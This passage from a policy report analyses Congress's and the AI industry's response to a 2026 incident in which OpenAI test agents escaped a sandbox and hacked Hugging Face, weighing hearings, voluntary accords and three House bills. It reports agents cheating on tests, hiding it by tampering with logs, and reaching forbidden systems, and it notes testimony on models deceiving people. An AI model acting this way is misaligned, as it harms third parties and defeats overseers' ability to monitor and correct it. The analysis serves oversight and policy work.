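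Senator Blumenthal slightly overstated his criticism of the outside investigation. Citing The New York Times, he wrote that OpenAI had allowed the investigators only one week of data. The agreed period was two and a half weeks, though nearly all the data came from the last week.

A day later, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to let federal cybersecurity agencies see the information they need to assess the risks of OpenAI's models. Van Hollen cited the Hugging Face attack but asked for future access, so his request was not really an inquiry into the incident.

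### A hearing without OpenAI

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on September 30, the day before OpenAI's answers were due. Five witnesses testified under oath: Chris Painter, president of METR; Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development; Paul Ohm, who teaches law at Georgetown University; and Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos.

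Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company received the invitation only the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Five days is short notice for a chief executive, and Hawley could have offered a later date. But OpenAI could also have sent someone else, such as a head of security, who might have known more about the events of June and July. Hugging Face had no witness there either.

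*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Painter gave the fullest account of the incident and mostly repeated the figures METR had published in August. But Painter put the number of agents OpenAI had launched at about 10,000, well below the tens of thousands in earlier accounts. A committee with access to OpenAI's records could have settled the number, though the difference does not affect the case against the company.

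Painter also told the senators that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. Painter said hacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". This agrees with METR's finding that most of the agents broke in to learn about the scoring. Painter's point was probably the most useful of the day for lawmakers, because a rule aimed only at hacking would miss the behaviour that led to the hack. Painter called for companies to disclose more about their models' capabilities and about incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

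Hobbhahn testified that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals, and that models are improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far off AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had found reasoning that was not entirely in English and could not be fully understood. Hobbhahn knew of no reliable technical solution and thought training another model to translate would be "very brittle". He recommended that Congress require outside evaluators to work inside AI companies during development and internal use, and that developers preserve the agents' written reasoning.

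Kokotajlo looked further ahead, to companies that put AI systems in charge of building their successors, with less and less human supervision. Gaudette came closest to the coalition's concern about critical infrastructure, describing an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had steered the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Because a human attacker was using the AI, the case shows what a misused model can do but is little evidence about agents escaping from a test. Gaudette added that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

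Senators also discussed competition with China and who should pay when an agent causes damage. Kim said policymakers do not know how many incidents there have been, because companies may never report many of them. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, also asked about incident reporting, so interest in the issue was bipartisan.

The hearing put METR's findings on the public record under oath, but it seems to have added few facts about the incident. In the published accounts, nobody explained why staff let the test continue on June 27 or who approved the restart. No witness was well placed to explain either, because METR had agreed with OpenAI not to examine the company's safeguards or its response, and the other witnesses had taken no part in the investigation.

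Hawley announced a bill on liability for AI companies the day before the hearing and two days before OpenAI's answers were due, so the answers could not have influenced the bill much.

By early December, neither OpenAI nor Hawley appeared to have published any answers to the 16 questions. The company may have replied privately, as companies often do when a committee asks for sensitive documents. Congress does not seem to have held another hearing on the incident.

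### Whether the letter made a difference

There is no direct evidence that the coalition's letter led to any of these inquiries. Ogles and Ramirez dated their request the same day as the letter and cited OpenAI's statements and press reports. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026) attributes the senator's letter to new reporting in The New York Times. Hawley cited OpenAI's August report and the warnings from AI researchers, which all came after the coalition's letter.

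Casar and the other House members came closest to the coalition's demands. Both groups said the AI had been loose for about four days, and both cited the same Politico article for that figure, so neither needed to copy it from the other. The House members' footnotes cite only company statements and news reports.

Some lawmakers were paying attention before the coalition wrote. Altman was due to meet Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, in the last week of July, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had already cited the incident at a July hearing as a reason to give the government's AI testing centre more resources. The signatories may have persuaded some members or their staff in private, but the news itself more easily explains the public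 record, since the demands for information came in bursts, after OpenAI's admission and again after the August reports.

Hawley, a Republican subcommittee chair, opened an investigation forty days after the letter, although FedScoop had doubted that a Republican-controlled Congress would act on the coalition's request. FedScoop was broadly right about the party as a whole, however. Hawley's call for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, Roll Call noted, and the other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stayed closer to the president's position. No full committee appears to have taken up the inquiry.

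### The November election

FedScoop had also suggested that the letter might preview what Democrats would pursue if they won a chamber of Congress. They won both on November 3, according to MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026). By November 22 they had won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026).

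When the new Congress begins on January 3, Democrats will chair the committees of both chambers. Most of the new House chairs will be able to issue subpoenas alone. If OpenAI refused to comply, Democrats could lose the votes of 40 of their own members and still win a House vote to go to court. A chair could then choose to subpoena answers to the questions Casar asked in August, when he had no power to compel a response.

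Hawley will lose his chair in the Senate. Kim, the current ranking member, would be a natural successor, and Ramirez is in the same position on the House cybersecurity subcommittee. But a party can reshuffle its members or give the subject to another committee. Senate rules might still require a Republican's consent for a subpoena. If Hawley became ranking member, he would have little reason to withhold consent in an investigation he began.

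A Democratic majority does not guarantee an inquiry into OpenAI. The new House majority's oversight plans set up a clash with the Trump administration, according to CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026). Investigations of the administration will compete with any OpenAI inquiry for staff and hearing time. By January the incident will be six months old, and the new chairs may prefer to move straight to legislation, especially if they think OpenAI's own report already justifies it.

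### How far Congress has met the first request

Public Citizen and the other signatories asked Congress to "immediately open a Congressional investigation into the incident". Apart from the delay, Hawley met the literal terms of this request on September 9. As chair of a subcommittee, he announced an investigation, demanded documents and took sworn testimony.

Public Citizen welcomed Hawley's investigation as an important step but "only a start", according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026). That is fair by the group's own standard, since in July it wanted oversight hearings, testimony from OpenAI's executives and a factual record of what happened. Congress has held one hearing on the incident, at which nobody from OpenAI spoke, and has published no findings.

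Congress has so far met the request in form but not in substance. The fuller factual record came from OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR, Redwood and independent researchers. Congress has added very little to it, and nothing about the decisions OpenAI's staff made between late May and July 19. Hawley can still seek a subpoena before January 3, and the next chairs can start again after that. Until one of them obtains the internal messages or questions the people who were on duty, OpenAI's account of those weeks will remain the only one.

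## Voluntary commitments and why the letter calls them insufficient

Congress has not forced OpenAI to change anything since July, so the company chose or agreed to most of its internal changes. Public Citizen and its co-signatories had written that voluntary commitments were "not, by themselves, sufficient". Three such arrangements existed or were under way when they wrote, and four more followed by early December.

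| Arrangement (2026 unless stated) | Who checks | Stated penalty for breaking it | Does it cover a test of a model never meant for release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | OpenAI's staff, leaders and board | None, though California law adds one | Only at the highest risk rating |
| Executive order, June | Federal agencies, if the developer invites them | None | Hardly |
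| Open Secure AI Alliance, July | Nobody | None | No |
| OpenAI's new internal rules, August | OpenAI | None | Yes |
| White House Accord, September | An auditor the company hires, and its board | None | Probably |
| METR staff at Anthropic, October | METR | None beyond a critical report | Probably |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, November | The assessors | None beyond a critical report | If the agreed scope includes it |

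### The June executive order

President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model", a label that depends on hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners.

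A developer that declines breaks no rule. The order also states that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The framework was not due until August 1, after the attack. Even if it had been ready in June, OpenAI could have followed it fully and still run the same test. OpenAI could have asked the NSA about its research prototype, since the framework was to be open to models still under development, but the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, and the prototype had no release date. The agencies would also have been measuring what the model could do, while the weak points in July were OpenAI's sandbox and monitoring.

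Outsiders cannot judge the finished framework because the White House did not publish it. Officials went through it with the large AI companies on August 4, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy too. On September 9, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to release the text. There may be good security reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, but those reasons don't obviously apply to the companies' commitments, which outsiders need to see to tell whether a company has kept them.

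### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates models in three areas, including cybersecurity. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

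Whether the framework covered the July test therefore depends on the model's rating. At High, the duty to have safeguards begins with deployment. The 2025 version also covers some agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, but running a benchmark is hardly deployment. If the research model was Critical, it should have had safeguards while OpenAI was still developing it. A model can qualify as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The agents found several such flaws in July, though perhaps not in enough well-defended systems to meet the definition. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts saw the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the critical level. OpenAI wrote in August that its Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities", but it has not told Representative Casar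 how it classified the models in the attack.

If the strictest protections apply only after the company has established that a model is dangerous, they aren't in place during the test that establishes this. A better rule would treat a new model as dangerous until the test is over.

OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it. In the 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework contains no penalty for violations, but since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to publish and follow a policy of this kind, so breaking one can now have legal consequences there.

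### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The alliance that the letter singled out has a different purpose, which is to give defenders capable AI tools they can run and modify themselves. Its founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, lists more than 100 partners and cites Hugging Face's trouble with the safety filters on commercial models as its main example of why defenders need such tools. Members contribute software, such as Microsoft's system in which several AI agents look for exploitable bugs and Nvidia's framework for making an agent's behaviour easier to trace and audit.

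The statement gives members no safety duties and names nobody to check on them. It also asks policymakers not to impose blanket restrictions on open models, which several of the members sell or depend on. HotHardware noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic were missing from the founding roster, and neither Google nor Meta is on the statement's list.

The letter was right that the alliance could not make anyone join, and the company whose agents had carried out the attack had not joined. The alliance might still reduce the damage from another escape. JFrog, which makes the package server that the agents took over, is a member, and better scanning tools might find the next flaw in such a server before an agent does. That would help a company contain its models without obliging it to monitor them.

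### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's own new rules address what went wrong much more directly. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment and moved staff to security and safety work. When OpenAI described the changes on August 26, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and some research was slowly resuming under new controls. These include more isolated sandboxes and stronger barriers between risky workloads and the internet, so that one compromised service should no longer be enough for an agent to escape.

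Two of the new rules would probably have made a difference in July:

- OpenAI must now monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during reinforcement learning and tests in which the model uses tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement extends to all other use with tools.
- When the monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

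Neither rule depends on a planned release, so both would have applied to the research prototype. On June 27 staff knew the alert was real but let the test continue. Under the second rule they would have had to stop it if OpenAI's system had rated the alert as severe enough. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but did not name those people. It is changing its training to reward models for reporting that a task is impossible or for stopping safely.

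These measures are sensible, and a legislature would struggle to write a rule as precise as the 30-minute one, but OpenAI decides what counts as severe, whether staff obeyed and when a pause can end. It released GPT-6 Astra within two weeks of announcing the changes. The release did not break the pause, which covered training, but no outsider had to agree that the company was ready.

The new rules also rely on leaders to act on what their staff tell them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It also notes that Altman had said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private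 investors. The delay suggests that OpenAI will sometimes put safety ahead of raising money, but its need for that much money is a reason to doubt that it always will.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Marius Hobbhahn asked the Senate to require outside evaluators inside AI companies, and two companies soon arranged something similar voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

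OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two specialise in studying how AI models work internally. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

Both arrangements are a clear improvement on the August investigation, when METR and Redwood had six days on site, weeks after the attack. An assessor who was already inside might have heard about the agents' message board in late May. Embedded staff also don't have to wait for a release, so they are well suited to watching internal tests. However, the scope of the assessors' work at OpenAI will matter a great deal. The August investigation excluded the company's safeguards and its response to the early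 alerts, and a similar limit would prevent the new assessors from examining the decisions that mattered most.

Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but not the same authority. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't end the examination. METR can't order Anthropic to fix a problem. It can publish a critical report, but that may be a strong sanction only for a company that markets itself on safety. METR also now works inside two competing developers, so it has more to lose if it gets a reputation for being hard to work with.

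### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an AI accord at the White House. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) puts the text at under 400 words. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

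Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and to ensure that it does not hack or access other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
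3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

The first layer clearly responds to the summer's incidents. It mentions training as well as deployment, so it should cover a research model that the company never plans to release, although the accord does not seem to mention internal tests by name. The fourth layer requires little new from OpenAI, whose board already had a Safety and Security Committee. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini in July that the committee oversaw the company's review of the attack.

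Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, but its text allows for later regulation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start", Basu reported, while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

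In October, the leaders of the government task force that oversees the accord warned AI companies that late notification of incidents and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The warning came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, an incident that a State Department spokesman described to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15.

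On December 3, the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to deadlines for the accord, which previously had none. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker. They "will aim" to meet by the same day, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

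A company can keep the December promise by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish, and none of the published accounts mentions a duty to show their findings to the government or the public. OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to count the assessors they already have. The deadline could give the other four companies their first outside examination of how they control their models, which would be worthwhile even without a published report.

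### The case for voluntary action

The best defence of these voluntary arrangements is that companies can put them in place faster than Congress can pass a law. OpenAI had new monitoring rules about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, while Congress took 21 months to pass a law after the second 737 MAX crash. Companies can also revise a badly designed voluntary rule within days. The accord is a weaker example because its first deadlines fall more than five months after the attack.

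OpenAI also disclosed more than the law clearly required. It told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of making the connection, then let in outside investigators and published a report that made its conduct look worse. An adversarial process might have revealed less, at least at first, because lawyers would have told staff to say as little as possible.

But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called the FBI, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI. OpenAI could be much slower to disclose when no victim had come forward, as with the Medicare breach in Australia. Anthropic did better with the three intrusions it found in its old records. Voluntary disclosure can work, but it depends on who runs the company and how much they expect to lose.

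The letter doesn't contradict most of this defence. Its signatories object to relying "exclusively" on voluntary commitments, so they can welcome all these measures and still want a law.

### What the later arrangements answer

The letter's objection has weakened most on independent evaluation. In July, OpenAI had no outsider watching the test, but by the end of November it had agreements with four organisations. Voluntary schemes now produce some independent evaluation, but the letter's complaint that they cannot ensure it still holds, because the companies choose their assessors and set the terms.

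Participation has changed little. The accord brought in OpenAI and Anthropic, which had stayed out of the alliance. Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop their own models, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, Stan reported. The developers most willing to sign are likely already doing some of the work, and a careless newcomer can decline to sign. Representative Trahan had made a similar complaint on X, in a post quoted by FedScoop, that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system".

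There are also no uniform standards yet. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop them, but the standards due in January are internal, which seems to let each company write its own. METR, one of the assessors, already has different publication terms with Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its report on one company is milder, readers may not know whether that company was safer or had more control over the text.

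The objection about consequences remains almost entirely unanswered. Neither the accord nor the December announcement specifies a penalty, and the task force has not explained what it will do to a company that reports late. The government has some leverage, since a company that ignored the task force might reasonably fear export controls like those Anthropic faced in June. But officials would decide case by case, without a published standard, and the threat is weakest for a model with no customers to lose, such as OpenAI's research prototype, which is the kind of model that did most of the damage in July.

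## Bills that would create binding safeguards and outside audits

Three House bills, all introduced before the coalition published its letter, would penalize companies for failing to meet duties that are voluntary under the White House accord. The earliest, introduced three weeks before the first public news of the hack, covers only incident reporting but fits the incident best. A bill on shutting down models may not apply to the hack, although one of its sponsors has cited the hack as a reason to pass it.

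### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the broadest of the three bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23. It takes up the part of the Great American AI Act that deals with the most capable models. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, counting later training such as reinforcement learning. The duties grow with the developer's size.

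| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each model it deploys; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
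| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

OpenAI almost certainly belongs in the top group. Commerce Department officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That is a strange choice, because training methods keep getting more efficient, so a future model could be just as dangerous with less computing power.

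The heaviest duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face took both of these forms, but the reported harm was far below these thresholds.

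Under the bill, a large developer's framework would have to explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it responds to a critical safety incident. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already addresses much of this, but OpenAI could not relax it below the federal minimum and would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking it.

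The compliance auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. An IVO also judges whether the framework and the company's monitoring are good enough, by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. Under the bill, the company could redact only the published version. In August, by contrast, OpenAI could redact the METR and Redwood report before anyone else saw it.

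The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could also face up to ten years in prison. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably prevent a repeat of June, when the government used export controls against Anthropic's models.

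The emergency power would have done little in July. The government did not know about the agents while they were inside Hugging Face's systems, and the Secretary would have struggled to show an imminent risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

### A reporting bill and a shutdown bill

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on June 25. Moran thought a separate reporting bill would attract bipartisan support more easily than a large package, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story.

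A developer would have to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. Reportable events include a model's attempts to evade oversight, get round safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems, and the discovery that a model has serious hacking abilities. Near misses also count when only luck or somebody outside the company prevented serious harm. The Secretary of Commerce would pass the most urgent reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours and the others within 30 days.

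Moran's bill also addresses the worry Laseter raised after the hack, that regulation would discourage companies from disclosing problems. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate or punish that developer, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger. Victims could still sue using evidence from other sources. A developer that failed to report could face penalties of up to $2 million a day. The Commerce Department could issue subpoenas to check compliance, a power the FRONTIER Act would not give it.

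Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop their most powerful systems, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. Developers would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, from slowing a system down to switching it off. Disobeying an order would cost up to $20 million a day.

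Lieu argues that the government's existing powers are too crude. The export-control order in June left officials with "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the bill in Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), saying developers should never deploy advanced models without a reliable off switch.

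That is sensible, but OpenAI could already stop its agents. What it lacked was a rule telling staff when to do so.

### Whether the bills reach an unreleased model

The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the research model that carried out most of the attack. The bill's computing threshold applies whether or not the developer plans a release, and its text repeatedly refers to internal use. OpenAI has not published how much computing power went into the model, but it called the model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model very likely passed the threshold. OpenAI would not have had to publish a report on the model, because that duty begins with deployment, but the duties on safety frameworks, incidents and IVOs would all have applied.

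Under Moran's reporting bill, the Commerce Department would decide which models to cover, based mainly on what they can do. The bill doesn't limit the choice to released models. An agent that can find unknown flaws and break into another company would be an obvious candidate for coverage.

The Kill Switch Act is much less certain to apply. It covers only companies that offer a powerful AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI would qualify because of its products, but the text does not make clear whether its duties would also apply to a prototype that no customer can use.

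An exemption for tests causes a bigger problem. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test when they escaped. Lieu could answer that the test legally ended when the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would point that out. Lieu gave "unauthorized hacks of other companies" as a reason to act in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). To cover hacks like this one, the sponsors should limit the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

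Moran's reporting bill has a narrower exemption, which covers only behaviour that testers set out to provoke and that does not suggest the model would act similarly in deployment. ExploitGym's designers wanted agents to attack programs on the test machines, not to leave the machines, so the exemption should not have protected OpenAI.

### When OpenAI would have had to report

The table shows the deadlines that would have applied if each bill had already been in force, had complete rules and had covered the event. The deadlines depend on when OpenAI knew enough to trigger them. The first date is approximate because OpenAI says only that a team noticed the agents' behaviour around then.

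| What OpenAI's staff saw | FRONTIER Act (72 hours) | AI Incident Reporting Act (7 days) | AI Kill Switch Act (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents and forbidden internet access, about May 26 | May 29 | June 2 | June 10 |
| Network alert traced to ExploitGym, June 27 | June 30 | July 4 | July 12 |
| Takeover of the package server, July 5 | July 8 | July 12 | July 20 |
| Alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests, July 19 | July 22 | July 26 | August 3 |

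OpenAI disclosed its responsibility publicly on July 21. It met all three of the bills' deadlines if they ran from July 19, but missed them all if they ran from any of the earlier events.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the only type of critical safety incident that clearly fits the early signs is "loss of control" of a model. It requires no injury or financial loss, so it is broader than the state definitions, which may not have covered this incident. But the bill does not define the phrase. OpenAI could argue that it has control of any agent it can switch off. A regulator could reply that an agent is out of control once it goes where its developer has forbidden it to go, even if someone could still switch it off.

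The July 5 takeover is the best early candidate for a reportable incident, because staff already knew that agents were using the package server as a way into the network. The reporting period starts when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. OpenAI would not have been excused just because its staff drew the wrong conclusion from those facts. It would have had to report by July 8, three days before agents took secrets from Hugging Face's live systems.

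The late-May sighting is a weaker case under this bill because the bill does not specify whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's. If a team's knowledge does not count, a company could delay its reports by keeping its managers poorly informed.

Moran's bill depends more on what the company actually believed, but its reportable events include a model's attempt to get round safeguards or gain unauthorised access. Staff saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, so OpenAI would have had to report even if they did not understand what the message board meant. The deadline would have been around June 2, seven weeks before the public announcement, and congressional leaders would have heard by early July at the latest, before the attack on Hugging Face began.

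A report alone would not have stopped the attack, because none of the bills would have required OpenAI to halt its test after an escape or to warn Hugging Face. The report would have gone confidentially to the Commerce Department, where officials would have had to recognize its importance and call OpenAI. They would have had more than five weeks to do that if the report had been due June 2, but three days if it had been due July 8.

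The gap would be easy to fill. In the minimum requirements for frameworks, the Under Secretary could include a duty to halt a test after an escape. Congress could add a duty to notify any company whose systems an agent has entered.

### Whether an auditor would have looked at the sandbox

The list of subjects for a company's framework includes the security of the model's files but not that of test environments. A compliance auditor checks a company against its own framework, and so might have had no reason to inspect OpenAI's sandbox or package server.

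An IVO would have had a better reason to see the test environment, because it must assess how a company monitors and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and a model's escape from its developer is one way such a risk can arise. The IVO could have asked for access, and OpenAI would have had to grant whatever was reasonably necessary. If OpenAI had limited the scope, the IVO would have had to describe the limit in its report.

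Even a good assessor might have missed the zero-day in the package server, but the lack of automatic monitoring for research tests would have been much easier to find. An assessor who interviewed staff in June might also have heard about the message board. But the IVO does not have to visit more than once every six months, and the suspicious activity before the attack lasted less than three months. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident, but that again depends on the company reporting the incident.

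### The conflict over state law

The letter's signatories want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The FRONTIER Act would instead set a maximum on the main subjects of state frontier AI laws. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office identifies the main targets as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Those states could argue from the word "new" that their existing requirements survive, though the sponsors plainly do not intend this.

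States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set conditions for their own purchases. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports under the federal law and sue for its penalties, but states could not write stricter rules on the subjects it covers.

The sponsors mainly argue that developers need one set of rules. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan promises "a single, clear national standard", and Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". Different rules in every state would waste money, and a company that had to file several reports during an emergency would have less time to deal with it. But the patchwork is still small,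 and the three state laws already share one definition of a critical safety incident, so Congress has little conflict to remove, at least on that point.

Part of the reason was political. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and another sponsor, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted one that could pass this Congress. Republicans who dislike regulation may accept federal duties in exchange for limits on the states, and that compromise may protect the public better than a stronger bill that fails.

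ARI thinks the bill's safeguards don't justify its limits on states. Carson objects in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that those limits would take effect immediately, while the market for independent assessors would take years to build. The bill's deadlines largely support this. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to open a channel for incident reports and write the rules for IVOs. Developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire compliance auditors. A developer would also have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If the department took the full 180 days to write the rules and granted that licence on the day it finished, the developer would have about 18 months in total. If a similar hack happened in the first few months, OpenAI might have no legal duty to report it to anyone.

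Carson also complains that the limits never expire. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier version that would have ended them after three years. The July bill displaces state law on fewer subjects but does so permanently. Carson also fears that loose drafting could affect laws that protect patients and consumers from ordinary AI failures. There are some grounds for this in the bill's clause on incident reporting, which refers to incidents involving "an AI model", not a frontier model. A state might therefore be unable to make the developer of a small medical AI report errors that harm patients.

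Congress could address the objection about timing by delaying each limit on the states until the matching federal duty takes effect. It could also restore the three-year expiry and restrict the clause to frontier models. None of these changes would satisfy the letter's signatories, who want states to remain free to go further. The disagreement is about whether Congress can be trusted to keep the rules up to date, and its record on AI so far supports the states' case.

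Neither of the other two bills would stop states from regulating developers, though Moran's reporting bill would prevent a state from using the information in a federal report against the company that filed it.

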